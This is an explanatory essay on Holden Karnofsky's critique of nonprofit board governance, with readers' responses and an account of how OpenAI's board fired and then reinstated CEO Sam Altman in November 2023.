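# "Nonprofit Boards Are Weird": Holden Karnofsky on board accountability and what it means for AI companies

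## Why does Karnofsky think nonprofit boards work badly?

A nonprofit's board of directors formally controls the organisation. By majority vote, it can replace the chief executive (CEO) and add or remove its own members. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, published in June 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued that this setup tends to work badly because it gives complete power to people who know little about the organisation, have no clear job and answer to nobody outside the board. He was writing about nonprofits in general, but his argument became especially relevant to artificial intelligence in November 2023, when the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its CEO, Sam Altman. Karnofsky had once sat on that board.

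When he wrote the essay, Karnofsky was one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on risks from AI and pandemics. The essay appeared on 23 June 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes, and on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion is about AI. It later appeared on the EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss how to do the most good with limited resources.

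Karnofsky's argument rests on personal experience. At the time he sat on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's own, and he had served on others before. He wrote that more than half of his opinions came from boards he was not on but had dealt with while making grants. He named no cases, and he warned that anything that looks like a veiled complaint about one organisation describes at least three. He was well placed to observe boards, but readers have no way to check his account, and many of the boards he observed belonged to organisations that one funder had chosen to support.

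### Karnofsky, OpenAI and Anthropic

Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board came with a grant. OpenAI was a young nonprofit research group when it approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal of $10 million a year for three years, under which Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) said the case for the grant depended on this partnership and not simply on what the money would pay for. A contributor to a later forum thread, *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, remembered Altman's attitude as a relaxed invitation to join in, not an attempt to sell a seat to close a deal.

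Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI's office about once a week, far more time than he later described as normal for a director. After Elon Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI listed four directors: Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, Karnofsky and Altman.

The 2017 grant announcement disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and lived in the same house as her brother Dario, then a researcher at OpenAI. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, which became one of OpenAI's main competitors. Karnofsky left the OpenAI board in autumn 2021, citing that potential conflict of interest, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which draws on nonprofit filings and archived web pages. Nobody announced the departure at the time, and the exact date is unknown.

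His ties to Anthropic have since grown closer. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists Dario Amodei as CEO and Daniela Amodei as president and chair of the board. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky joined the company in January 2025. The Berkman Klein Center's biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, describes him as a member of technical staff who works mainly on designing the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary commitments on managing the risks of more advanced models. He has also disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife.

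Karnofsky wrote the essay less than a year after leaving OpenAI's board, while his wife was helping to run a rival. The essay never mentions OpenAI, and its general argument can be judged without that history. The history matters more when a reader applies the argument to AI companies, because Karnofsky has a stake in two of them.

### How a nonprofit board works

Karnofsky describes a typical board as having three to ten members, most of whom have jobs elsewhere, and meeting every few months. The CEO and other staff set much of the agenda, give general updates, and ask the board to approve what it has to, such as the budget. A majority of directors can formally do anything, up to dissolving the organisation, but they rarely vote on anything whose outcome seems undecided. Many employees could not say who the directors are.

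A board can end up approving a lot on the staff's word through a "consent agenda", which a LessWrong reader of *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* had seen many nonprofits use. Staff send directors a list of routine items about a week ahead, and any director can pull an item out for discussion. The board then passes the rest in a single unanimous vote. This leaves more time for matters that deserve discussion, but only if somebody reads the list closely enough to identify them.

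Karnofsky complains that when directors ask energetic questions and make demands, they usually seem to be causing chaos and wasting everyone's time. He adds that on the rare occasion when a board should act, for instance by replacing the CEO, its members often seem checked out, and it is hard to see how they would have learned of the problem.

### The ownership model

To explain why, Karnofsky starts from a rule about running anything well, which he calls the "ownership" model. For any task there should be one person who has four things together:

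- power, meaning the authority to make the decisions the task requires;
- engagement, meaning enough time and attention to understand it;
- responsibility, meaning that everyone agrees who gets the credit or the blame;
- accountability, meaning that something happens to that person if the task goes badly.

Problems arise when a person has some but not all of the following: power, responsibility, engagement and accountability. A responsible person without power cannot do much, and a powerful person who is not paying attention or faces no consequences can do a dreadful job for a long time. Karnofsky thinks an ordinary company mostly keeps the four together, except on its board. The CEO has all of them for the whole company, and each manager below has all of them for some part of it.

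| | Power | Engagement | Responsibility | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO | Leads the organisation's decisions | Full-time | Clear: credit and blame go to the CEO | The board can dismiss the CEO |
| For-profit board | Can dismiss the CEO | Low | Clear for the board as a whole (financial value), unclear for each director | Shareholders can replace directors |
| Nonprofit board | Can dismiss the CEO, dissolve the organisation and choose its own members | Low, often a few hours a year | Unclear for the board as a whole and for each director | Only the other directors can remove a director |

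Both kinds of board suffer from the bystander effect, where each person in a group assumes that someone else will act. Members of a nonprofit board may also disagree about what counts as success. Karnofsky gives the example of an organisation whose mission is to help animals everywhere. One director may take that to mean helping as many animals as possible, which would mean focusing on farm animals. Another may take it to mean continuing to help the animals the organisation has always helped. The two could reach opposite verdicts on the same CEO's work, with no share price or profit figure to settle the matter. He thinks nonprofits make things worse by filling seats with celebrities and big donors instead of people picked for the job.

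Like nonprofit directors, shareholders have ultimate control of their organization, many of them give it little attention, and nobody can fire them. Karnofsky explains in a footnote why they are still more accountable. Shareholders gain or lose money with the company, and they make up for their low engagement by choosing a board to represent them, which they can hold to account. Nonprofit directors have no equivalent group overseeing them.

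This answer is good when shareholders are strong, but weaker otherwise. *Corporate Governance Without Shareholders* (Dent, 2014) cites the legal scholar Paul Davies's warning that management is likely to "capture" the board when a company has no strong shareholders. A company with thousands of small, passive investors may therefore be closer to a nonprofit than it appears in the table. Karnofsky has no experience of for-profit boards, but he guesses that about half of what he says applies to them and that they are about half as weird.

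Legal scholars had made the point about accountability well before Karnofsky, who claims no originality. Dent argued that boards without strong shareholders do not make organisations efficient. Arom (2020), in *Members as Monitors*, observed that business corporations long ago rejected the idea of directors checked only by their consciences, while such boards are the norm among nonprofits. Karnofsky's contribution is to consider accountability together with engagement and responsibility. Accountability concerns who could punish or remove a bad director. Karnofsky also asks whether a director would notice that something was wrong, and whether anyone on the board would think it was their job to deal with it. A nonprofit could acquire a powerful outside monitor and still have a board that lacks both engagement and responsibility.

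### Nobody has a theory of the job

Karnofsky also complains that he could find no standard reference on how to be a director. He wanted convincing answers to some basic questions. When the CEO asks for approval, should a director defer, run a quick sanity check, or insist on being personally persuaded? How much effort should a director put into learning about the organisation? What should prompt a board to consider a new CEO, and how can a board tell whether it is doing well? He asked many people for recommendations and skimmed around ten books. The best was *Boards That Lead*, by the management writer Ram Charan and others, which is about for-profit companies.

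Karnofsky got no clearer answers from directors than from books. When he interviews prospective board members about these questions, most say they don't really know and ask what he thinks. Without a theory of their role, he says, some boards micromanage the CEO on whatever topics come up, while others approve whatever the CEO suggests, including changes to the board's own membership. The closest thing he found to a shared view was investor Reid Hoffman's traffic-light framework for deciding when a board should leave the CEO alone and when it should look for a new one. Karnofsky thinks the framework is good but incomplete.

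Readers on LessWrong suggested several theories of how boards should work that Karnofsky had not mentioned. The founder of one nonprofit had adopted John Carver's "Policy Governance" model, under which the board decides what the organisation should accomplish, for whom, by when and at what cost, and the staff decide how to do it. Another reader recommended Robert Greenleaf's essays on trustees, which call for boards to be much more engaged within a narrow remit. *Searching for Optimal Governance on the Nonprofit Board* explains that directors also have a legal duty to oversee executives' pay, their financial and operational decisions, and the organisation's planning and faithfulness to its mission.

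Theories of the board's job do exist, and Karnofsky partly concedes this. He says most of his points are in some book or other, but a sensible and complete account is hard to find. His complaint is more convincing about directors than about the literature. A director can know that the law requires overseeing the CEO and still not know what to read before the next meeting. And the founder who had adopted Carver's model still found the mixture of high power and low engagement the hardest part of having a board. This founder estimated that a healthy organisation's board faces an extremely important decision every three to five years, and will probably lack the information to make it well. The board then has to guess, or at best delay the decision while it catches up.

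### Is the problem boards, or bad boards?

One reader who had served on about ten boards over sixteen years agreed with nearly all of the criticisms but thought the title was wrong. The reader said the criticisms describe poorly governed boards, perhaps 30 to 70 percent of all boards, and that there are well-known ways to govern better. For example, a board can insist on a strategic plan, which gives it a firmer basis than a mission statement for judging the CEO, and it can invite staff to assess the board's work. Karnofsky broadly agreed with the suggestions but called them partial remedies that often cause problems of their own.

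This dispute is old. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Problem Boards or Board Problem* (2003) put the same choice in its title. Training programmes, consultancies and guidebooks for boards had multiplied over the previous two decades, yet people still widely regarded the board as a problematic institution. The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, gathered evidence broader than any one person's experience in its National Survey of Nonprofit Governance, which covered more than 5,100 nonprofits. An analysis of the results identified weaknesses in how boards function, and argued that legal regulation could not fix them unless practice inside boards changed too. It also stressed how much nonprofits differ from one another, which is a reason to be cautious when generalising about nonprofit boards.

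A determined board seems able to fix some of the four problems in Karnofsky's diagnosis, but not all of them. It can improve its engagement and division of labour, as Karnofsky set out to do at OpenAI with planned weekly visits and a shared brief for safety and governance. But good habits don't make a board accountable. If a lazy board replaces a diligent one, no outsider has the standing to bring the diligent one back unless the organisation's rules provide for it.

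The same experienced reader pointed out that a nonprofit can write its bylaws so that other people can remove directors, and that it should do so at the start, since boards are reluctant to give up power later. In many associations, the members elect the board. The national effective altruism groups in France, Norway and Germany, for example, hold board elections every one or two years. Another reader had served on the eight-seat board of a student housing cooperative, where two outside institutions appointed one director each, the full membership elected two, and each of the four houses chose one. Arom found that all fifty American states and the District of Columbia have statutes on nonprofit membership, and argued that ordinary charities could also use them for oversight.

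Karnofsky's claim that only a board can fire its own members therefore describes the usual arrangement, which the law does not require. He accepted that elections could suit membership organisations. For most others, he wondered who would get a vote, and he said he had seen few examples of boards that answer to outsiders. His doubt is serious, because a charity that distributes malaria nets has no obvious electorate, and even a supporter of elected boards conceded that the average member often knows too little to judge a director. Elections let people outside the board dismiss directors, but those people may be less engaged than the directors are.

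State laws also allow a smaller fix. *Beyond the Board* (2019) collects statutes that let nonprofits put people who are not directors on committees with some of the board's powers, such as the audit committees that California requires of some charities. Adding these people can bring in more time or expertise, but it does little for accountability as long as the board picks them.

### Who else holds a nonprofit to account?

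Donors might also hold a nonprofit's CEO accountable. A commenter on LessWrong thought it odd to call the board the only check on a CEO, when large funders have enormous power over small organisations and often investigate them thoroughly. Another had seen big donors threaten to remove an executive director. Karnofsky would have known about donors' influence, having gained a board seat through a grant. His essay partly answers the objection. A CEO who fails to raise money will be found out quickly, but one who does a horrible job at the mission can still raise plenty, so donations don't reveal that failure.

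In the same discussion, a retired management consultant described a case of how funders can control an organisation. The client was a local government agency that helped chronically unemployed residents. It was funded by more than a dozen grants, each with its own strict reporting rules, and about twenty administrators handled the reports. When a new director asked them for summaries of the agency's work as a whole, many refused. When she pressed them, they complained to members of the city council, who took their side because nobody wanted to risk the grant money. Each funder held the agency closely accountable, but only for its own grant. In the consultant's experience, funders rarely care what the rest of the organisation is doing, and boards tend to defer to them even when that undermines the CEO the board chose.

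The law is another check. In the United States, a state's attorney general oversees charities on behalf of the public, and can investigate them and sue directors for misusing charitable assets. Directors can also be personally liable for some failures, which is why one LessWrong reader advised anyone joining a board to ask whether the organisation carries insurance for its directors. "Zero accountability" is therefore an exaggeration if it means that nothing can happen to a director. But these powers work best against theft, self-dealing and the diversion of charitable money. They are poorly suited to the failure that worries Karnofsky, in which a director breaks no law, turns up four times a year and never notices that the CEO is doing a bad job. The people a charity serves are even less able to hold such a director to account, and *Courts, Constituencies, and the Nonprofit Sector* (2016)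 argues that the law should take account of how little power they have in the charity's governance.

### Do boards have as much power as Karnofsky says?

One commenter disputed the assumption, made throughout the argument so far, that boards are powerful. The commenter argued that in normal times a director can do little more than advise the CEO, and that a mid-level employee often has more influence over the organisation's direction. On this view, the board's only real power is to choose a successor when a CEO resigns or is on the way out. Another reader had seen boards that were unwilling to use even that power, because they had promised never to replace the CEO or felt that the CEO outranked them socially.

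Karnofsky and his critic disagree partly because they use the word "power" differently. Karnofsky means formal power, which is what a board may do under its bylaws, while his critic means effective power, which is what a board can make happen when other people resist. Karnofsky's own account of rubber-stamp votes and agendas written by staff suggests that boards have much less effective power than formal power. If so, his diagnosis should distinguish between two problems that call for different remedies. A board may be dangerous because it is careless with great power, or useless because it can't overcome resistance.

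The gap is likely to be widest where the CEO is also the founder. A LessWrong reader argued that Karnofsky had in mind large nonprofits with many small donors and a mission that doesn't depend on who is in charge, whereas many nonprofits begin as one person's project. If the founder leaves, the remaining "zombie org" will probably die soon, so the power to replace the CEO is in effect the power to close the organisation. The reader suggested that the board of such a nonprofit should wind it up in an orderly way when its donors would want that, and otherwise be supportive or stay neutral.

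Karnofsky partly answers this objection. He says a year-old nonprofit with three employees should not spend much energy on building a great board. Two or three people whom the founder trusts are enough, he says, ideally people who would fire the founder if that were right. He suggests that organisations ask what the worst outcome would be if the board stayed disengaged. If it is a modest budget badly spent, a weak board is tolerable. But this test depends on the stakes, and the reader's objection was about dependence on one person. The essay offers no separate advice for a nonprofit that has a great deal at stake and a founder whom nobody can easily replace.

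## What should a board member do, and when should the board step in?

Directors who spend only a few hours a year on a nonprofit can't supervise all of it. Karnofsky therefore proposes that they concentrate on a few main duties, where they form their own judgment instead of deferring to the CEO, and otherwise leave the CEO alone.

### The main duties

The most basic duty is judging the CEO's performance. Karnofsky gives the board three others:

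- Guarding its own powers. A CEO might want to sign a contract that makes the nonprofit seek a third party's permission for certain decisions, move major assets to an affiliate that the board doesn't control, or rewrite the mission statement or bylaws. The CEO's interests in such cases may differ from the board's.
- Watching for large, irreversible risks, above all the risk that the nonprofit collapses.
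- Controlling its own membership, which means adding and removing directors and reviewing how well the board works.

These three duties keep the board able to act on its judgment of the CEO. Replacing the CEO achieves little if the nonprofit has already gone bankrupt or its important assets now belong to someone else. And if the CEO picks the directors, the CEO is choosing who will evaluate their performance.

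Karnofsky asks nonprofit boards to take on voluntarily some duties similar to those the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) imposes on its listed companies. NYSE's *303A.00 Corporate Governance Standards* (2016) requires a committee of only independent directors to select or recommend candidates for the board, and another such committee to evaluate the CEO against set goals. Companies in which one person or group holds more than half the votes are exempt.

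### Staying out of the way

Karnofsky wants directors to read a budget mainly for signs of bankruptcy or legal trouble. When staff describe a project, directors should ask what it reveals about the CEO. They can comment on other things, but should make clear that the CEO is free to ignore those comments and move the meeting on.

Staff may not feel free to ignore advice from a board member, who could help fire their boss. In *Le modèle Policy Governance et les organismes sans but lucratif* (2001), John and Miriam Carver say board members should give no advice unless staff ask for it. Otherwise, a CEO whose plan fails can say that a board member suggested it.

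A board member's job is odd because it combines the main duties with restraint elsewhere. A nonprofit can go for years without any serious question about its CEO. During that time a good director mostly agrees, but still has to know enough about the organisation to start a fight when necessary.

### The traffic-light framework

Reid Hoffman's traffic-light framework offers a way to decide when that time has come. Hoffman, who cofounded LinkedIn, described it in an interview with Elad Gil, *Board and CEO transitions and other governance issues*:

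- Green means that the CEO makes the decisions and the board advises. The CEO should still talk to the board before a very big step, such as selling the company, and that conversation may end the green light.
- Yellow means that the board has a question about whether this is the right CEO.
- Red means that the board knows it needs a new CEO. The current one may stay for a while, and may not yet know. A red light can lead to an agreed search for a successor or to a replacement who starts the same day.

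Hoffman's main warning is that inexperienced directors leave the CEO in yellow indefinitely, which hamstrings both the CEO and the company. A CEO who may soon be replaced will struggle to recruit a deputy or commit to a three-year plan. The directors must therefore agree that they are in yellow, how long it will last, and what would move them back to green or on to red. For example, a board might allow itself three months to interview senior staff and see whether a delayed programme gets back on schedule.

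Karnofsky thinks the framework leaves out what the board must do during green. A board that is delighted with its CEO still has to choose directors, protect its powers and watch for disaster. It may be most tempted to sign those powers away when it trusts the CEO completely.

Hoffman also wants directors to do more during green, but he has a different kind of work in mind. He told Gil that it is only partly right to say a board exists to hire, fire and pay the CEO. He thinks a director should come to each meeting with the most helpful idea they can offer, and phrase it as a question. He was talking about startups, whose directors often have knowledge and contacts that the company couldn't hire. He also warned that bringing in an outside expert to replace a startup's CEO usually goes badly, because outsiders tend to lack a founder's commitment and moral authority. Even a board that follows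 the framework perfectly can therefore reach red with nobody suitable to appoint.

### Which decisions deserve the board's attention?

"Large, irreversible risks" could cover almost anything, so Karnofsky offers some rough thresholds. He thinks a board should pay serious attention to:

- a financial decision that raises the chance of running out of money and closing by at least 10 percentage points;
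- a transfer of about a third or more of the nonprofit's valuable things, such as money or intellectual property, to a body the board doesn't control;
- a doubling or halving of the workforce.

The board should also step in if the nonprofit has no audit or an auditor has flagged weak financial controls, and stay involved until everyone agrees on a plan to fix the problem. A nonprofit that is vulnerable to bad publicity should have a crisis plan. Questionable spending alone isn't a reason to step in, and neither is a decision that might attract a hostile article, unless the director personally finds it unethical.

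Consider an invented nonprofit with 60 employees, whose assets are almost entirely intellectual property. Its CEO proposes an expansion that involves three changes.

| Proposed change | Size | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of insolvency rises from 5% to 12% | 7 percentage points | 10 percentage points | Below |
| 40% of the intellectual property moves to an affiliate outside the board's control | 40% | About a third | Above |
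| Staff grow from 60 to 130 | 2.2 times | 2 times | Above |

The board should look closely at the transfer and the hiring, though the thresholds don't settle whether it should approve them. The rise in insolvency risk is below the threshold, but the risk would more than double, and the estimate probably comes from the people who want to expand. If the real risk after expansion were 15%, the rise would reach the threshold. A second expansion next year could add another 7 points, for a total of 14, and neither decision would count as serious. The board would probably discuss the risk anyway, since it can't assess 70 new salaries without asking how the nonprofit will pay them.

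Whether the transfer meets Karnofsky's threshold also depends on how the board measures it. The threshold is a third of all the nonprofit's valuable things, so transferring 40% of the intellectual property meets it only if intellectual property makes up at least 83% of the total. If the nonprofit also owned a building and had large cash reserves, the transfer could fall below the threshold. But if the transfer included the one dataset on which all the nonprofit's work depends, the directors should care about it whatever the percentage.

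Karnofsky says all this is a judgment call. He suggests the full board reserve about an hour a year for such risks, and spend more time on one if at least a third of the directors think it is serious. On a nine-member board, three worried directors could get the insolvency risk discussed even though it is below the threshold.

### Who should be on the board?

Karnofsky's most important test for a director is whether they will get the CEO replaced if, and only if, that would be good for the nonprofit's mission. Passing requires understanding the mission and caring about it enough to create conflict. Temperament also matters, so someone you can't imagine causing conflict is a poor choice, and so is someone who feels useless when there is nothing to object to.

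He says most nonprofits look for other things:

- Fame. Well-known people make the organisation look good, but they often have little time for the job, and many don't want any conflict.
- Fundraising. Being good at bringing in money doesn't make someone good at judging a CEO.
- Narrow expertise. A nonprofit can hire experts to advise it. It needs one on the board only if directors couldn't otherwise judge the CEO, for instance because they couldn't tell whether its research was any good.

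Karnofsky also warns against directors who pay little attention to the nonprofit but greatly value their friendship with the CEO, and he would limit the number of employees on the board because they report to the CEO. Hoffman uses nearly the opposite test. He told Gil he asks whether the CEO would want to spend an hour or two a week with a prospective director on the hardest problems. Someone who passes may be an excellent adviser but may find it very hard to fire the CEO.

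Karnofsky suggests that major funders and leaders of the community the nonprofit serves are good candidates for the board. But Julia Wise, who was reviewing possible reforms for effective altruism organisations, warned in *Advice for EA boards* (2023) that staff and other directors may be less honest in front of a funder they want to impress.

The main difficulty with Karnofsky's test is that nobody can see the result in advance. Most directors never face the decision, so whoever chooses them has to rely on clues, such as whether a candidate can explain where they would get closely involved and where they would hold back. The test also doesn't settle disagreements about what the mission means. One reader of Karnofsky's essay had seen boards that were unwilling to replace their CEO, and thought such a board should gracefully replace itself with people who would.

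Karnofsky would also limit boards to ten members and ask whether each candidate is one of the ten best people in the world for the seat. Another reader recalled a 1944 American intelligence sabotage manual that told agents to make committees as large as possible, and never smaller than five.

### How can directors find out what is going on?

Even a well-chosen director can't judge a CEO using only what the CEO reports. Karnofsky describes a common stalemate in which directors know too little to get involved, and employees, who know far more, are too intimidated by the directors to tell them much. He recommends several practices that he has seen help.

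One option is to make a director the staff liaison. This person talks to employees often, offers them confidentiality and tries to earn their trust, perhaps by holding office hours or attending company events.

Karnofsky also finds it useful to review the CEO regularly, though he admits that this has many limitations. Typically, one director interviews the people who report directly to the CEO, and perhaps others, and combines what they say with information about the organisation's progress. But staff hold back even when the director promises anonymity, which is understandable if only five people report to the CEO. The reviewer also often lacks important facts, and the information about the organisation's progress often comes from the organisation itself.

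The board should also meet without the CEO or other staff. Karnofsky would schedule these closed sessions and hold them whether or not anyone asks for one, because a director who says yes when the chair offers a session appears to have a complaint. The National Association of Corporate Directors' *Executive Sessions* (2024) notes that the New York Stock Exchange requires at least one such session a year and the Nasdaq exchange at least two.

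Finally, directors should divide up the work. One might review the accounts for the whole board, while two others look into one aspect of the CEO's performance. The chair is responsible for whether the board does its job, and helps set the agenda so that the CEO doesn't control it. If the chair is the CEO or another employee, the board should also have a lead independent director to do these things. Karnofsky would like directors to review one another too, but he has rarely seen it happen and knows of no version with a good track record.

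He says these practices help somewhat but don't fully solve the problems, especially those peculiar to nonprofits. Closed sessions let directors speak frankly but give them no new information. Directors can learn more through the liaison and the CEO review, but only if employees are willing to talk. NYSE rules give directors of listed companies other sources of information. The audit committee must meet separately with the company's internal auditors, and the company must publish a way for anyone to contact the directors who aren't managers. A small nonprofit probably couldn't afford an internal audit department, but it could easily publish an email address for contacting such directors.

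### Other ways to do the job

A reader on LessWrong suggested, as an untested idea, that directors hold frequent confidential conversations with randomly chosen employees. The reader first thought each director should keep what they learned private, then agreed with someone else that directors should be able to share it with the whole board. Random selection means neither the CEO nor the angriest employees decide whom the board hears from. At a nonprofit with 60 employees, ten conversations a year would reach a sixth of the staff. That might reveal widespread unhappiness but could easily miss a problem known only to two people on the finance team.

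Under Carver's Policy Governance, by contrast, the board writes down its goals and what the CEO must not do, and the CEO is free to do anything else. The sample limits in *Le modèle Policy Governance et les organismes sans but lucratif* forbid the CEO from borrowing more than $200,000, making a single purchase above $100,000, or buying or selling property. The board judges the CEO only by comparing evidence with what it wrote down. The evidence may come from the CEO, an outsider such as an auditor, or occasionally the board's own inspection.

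The Carvers' view conflicts with several of Karnofsky's suggestions. They think a board can't hold a CEO responsible for finances that a treasurer also judges by personal standards. They would not let a committee have authority over any of the staff, or let the board judge employees below the CEO. A review based on what colleagues think of the CEO would also break their rule that the CEO should know the criteria in advance.

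Directors may fear that they see only what managers want them to see. Carver Policy Governance, the model's official website, says a board can take control by stating what it expects and demanding credible evidence. This works well for problems the board has foreseen, but less well for trouble that nobody thought to ask about, which a staff liaison might hear about over lunch. There is also little evidence that the model makes nonprofits more effective. Nobbie (2001), in *Testing the Implementation, Board Performance and Organizational Effectiveness*, found that nonprofits using it differed significantly from a random sample in how far they achieved their goals and how satisfied their CEOs were, but didn't differ from a second comparison group on any measure of effectiveness.

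Other suggestions would change who does the work. A reader on the EA Forum pointed to a proposal for two boards in a handbook by Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities. An informal advisory board offers expertise, contacts and prestige but has no legal power, while a formal board oversees the finances and evaluates the leadership. Nonprofits could then involve celebrities and experts without making them responsible for firing the CEO. A LessWrong reader wanted small nonprofits to draw most of their directors from a shared pool of trained people whom funders trust, and to pay a separate organisation to run their board meetings. The reader acknowledged that this could backfire badly if the people in charge of the pool did a poor job.

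### How have others used the advice?

Wise's guide repeats the advice on closed sessions, crediting Karnofsky, and also suggests interviews with junior staff, office hours, and fixed terms, so that directors leave unless the board reappoints them. It estimates that directors need at least two hours a month for board work once a nonprofit has about five full-time employees. One organisation with more than 40 employees estimated that its staff spent 20 hours a month supporting the board, and another of similar size estimated about six. The people Wise consulted did not agree on which reforms organisations should prioritise, though many wanted directors with legal or financial skills.

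Another guide on the EA Forum, compiled for a new nonprofit, copies several of Karnofsky's thresholds and his test for directors. It places him at the narrow end of a range of views on what boards should do. BoardSource, which advises nonprofit boards, wants directors to set the organisation's long-term vision as well. The researcher Michael Aird sees directors mainly as advisers, and wants above all to avoid people who might misuse their legal powers, for example by replacing the CEO for bad reasons. Aird's standard covers only half of Karnofsky's test, since a director who would never replace anyone would meet it.

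David Manheim, founder of the nonprofit ALTER, partly followed Karnofsky's advice for a couple of years before coming to doubt it. In *Who sets my org's agenda?* (2026), he described a board meeting that went well. Most directors came, had read the papers, and asked thoughtful questions. But they didn't weigh priorities against each other or tell him that anything was a mistake. Funders hadn't set the strategy either, since their grants covered broad areas and he had chosen which ones to apply for, so he had ended up in charge of the strategy by default.

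Manheim thinks how much say a board should have depends on the nonprofit. A founder may be the best person to choose a research group's directions, but a hospital's board should have more say because straying from the mission does more harm there. He came to disagree somewhat with Karnofsky, arguing that a board that only oversees the CEO wastes much of what its members know. One commenter replied that directors are usually unpaid and busy, so the full-time leader has to set priorities. Manheim mostly agreed and said he didn't know how much effort a small nonprofit should expect from its board.

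Karnofsky and Manheim disagree less than they seem to, because Karnofsky lets directors offer opinions on strategy as long as the CEO can ignore them. Manheim raises a harder question when he asks who would notice if priorities slowly drifted. A nonprofit can drift for years without doubling its staff, transferring its assets or risking bankruptcy, so it would not cross any of Karnofsky's thresholds for involving the board. Directors would have to catch the drift when they evaluate the CEO, and they can do that only if they already have their own view of what the nonprofit should be working on.

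## What did the firing of Sam Altman show about the argument?

Seventeen months after Karnofsky published his essay, OpenAI's board fired its CEO, Sam Altman. Karnofsky thinks nonprofit boards are badly equipped to dismiss a CEO. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him had left the board.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

OpenAI started as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the earliest), and the nonprofit would get the rest. The board's duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI warned investors that they might never make any money. Microsoft had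 committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

The board therefore resembled the ones Karnofsky describes, but it controlled a fast-growing business. Neither employees with a financial stake in the company nor the partner that supplied its computing power could vote on who ran it.

At the start of 2023 the board had nine members. Three left that year: Reid Hoffman, who devised the traffic-light framework; Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The other directors couldn't agree on replacements. Of the six who remained, three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The three from outside the company were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who had previously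 worked at Open Philanthropy.

### The five days

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to fire Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They said Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim CEO. Microsoft found out shortly before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

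Altman flew home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", where he spent more than twelve hours a day on calls. McCauley later testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were telling employees there had been an "evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

By Sunday night the board had replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, after two other people had turned the job down. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed their letter and said he regretted his part in the firing. Even Shear couldn't get a full explanation from the directors, and he threatened to leave if they didn't give him one.

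The two sides reached a deal late on 21 November. Altman returned as CEO but not as a director. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-CEO of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

### What the directors say they weren't told

Much of the directors' story became public in spring 2026, when a court in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission. Toner testified that she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. She wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She had also said on a 2024 podcast that Altman didn't tell the board he owned OpenAI's startup investment fund.

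Other complaints were about safety. In winter 2022, Altman told the board that a safety panel shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft had also released an early version of the technology in India without completing a required safety review. Altman briefed the directors for hours at a board meeting without mentioning this, and McCauley learned of it only because an employee stopped her on her way out.

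Toner said no single act led to the firing. It began when Sutskever brought her serious concerns about Altman's honesty. Sutskever had been thinking about these concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In recorded testimony quoted in Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), Murati similarly described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

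Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz added documents to these recollections in a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed their findings, including the India episode, in *OpenAI #16*. Sutskever had compiled about seventy pages of Slack messages and other material for the board, and sent it as disappearing messages because he was afraid of Altman. Farrow and Marantz found no single decisive piece of evidence in this material or in notes that Dario Amodei had kept, but they described "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" (quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness*, 2026). One allegation was that Altman had offered the same job to two people.

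A case made of many small incidents is hard to explain in a press release, since readers tend to judge it by its weakest example. That may be partly why the board said so little. The witnesses also have interests of their own, since Amodei, Sutskever and Murati now lead companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever and Murati raised their concerns while they were still senior executives there, and their accounts broadly agree with those of two outside directors.

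### The replies and the law firm's review

Altman disputes parts of these accounts and says he doesn't remember others. Taylor and Summers answered Toner and McCauley in The Economist in 2024. They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. They added that they had found Altman forthcoming in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

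The new board had also hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions:

- The directors fired Altman because they had lost trust in him. They did not do so because of worries about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors and customers.
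- They had the authority to fire him, but his conduct did not require it.
- They acted quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.
- They believed that firing him would ease problems in management, and did not expect it to destabilise the company.

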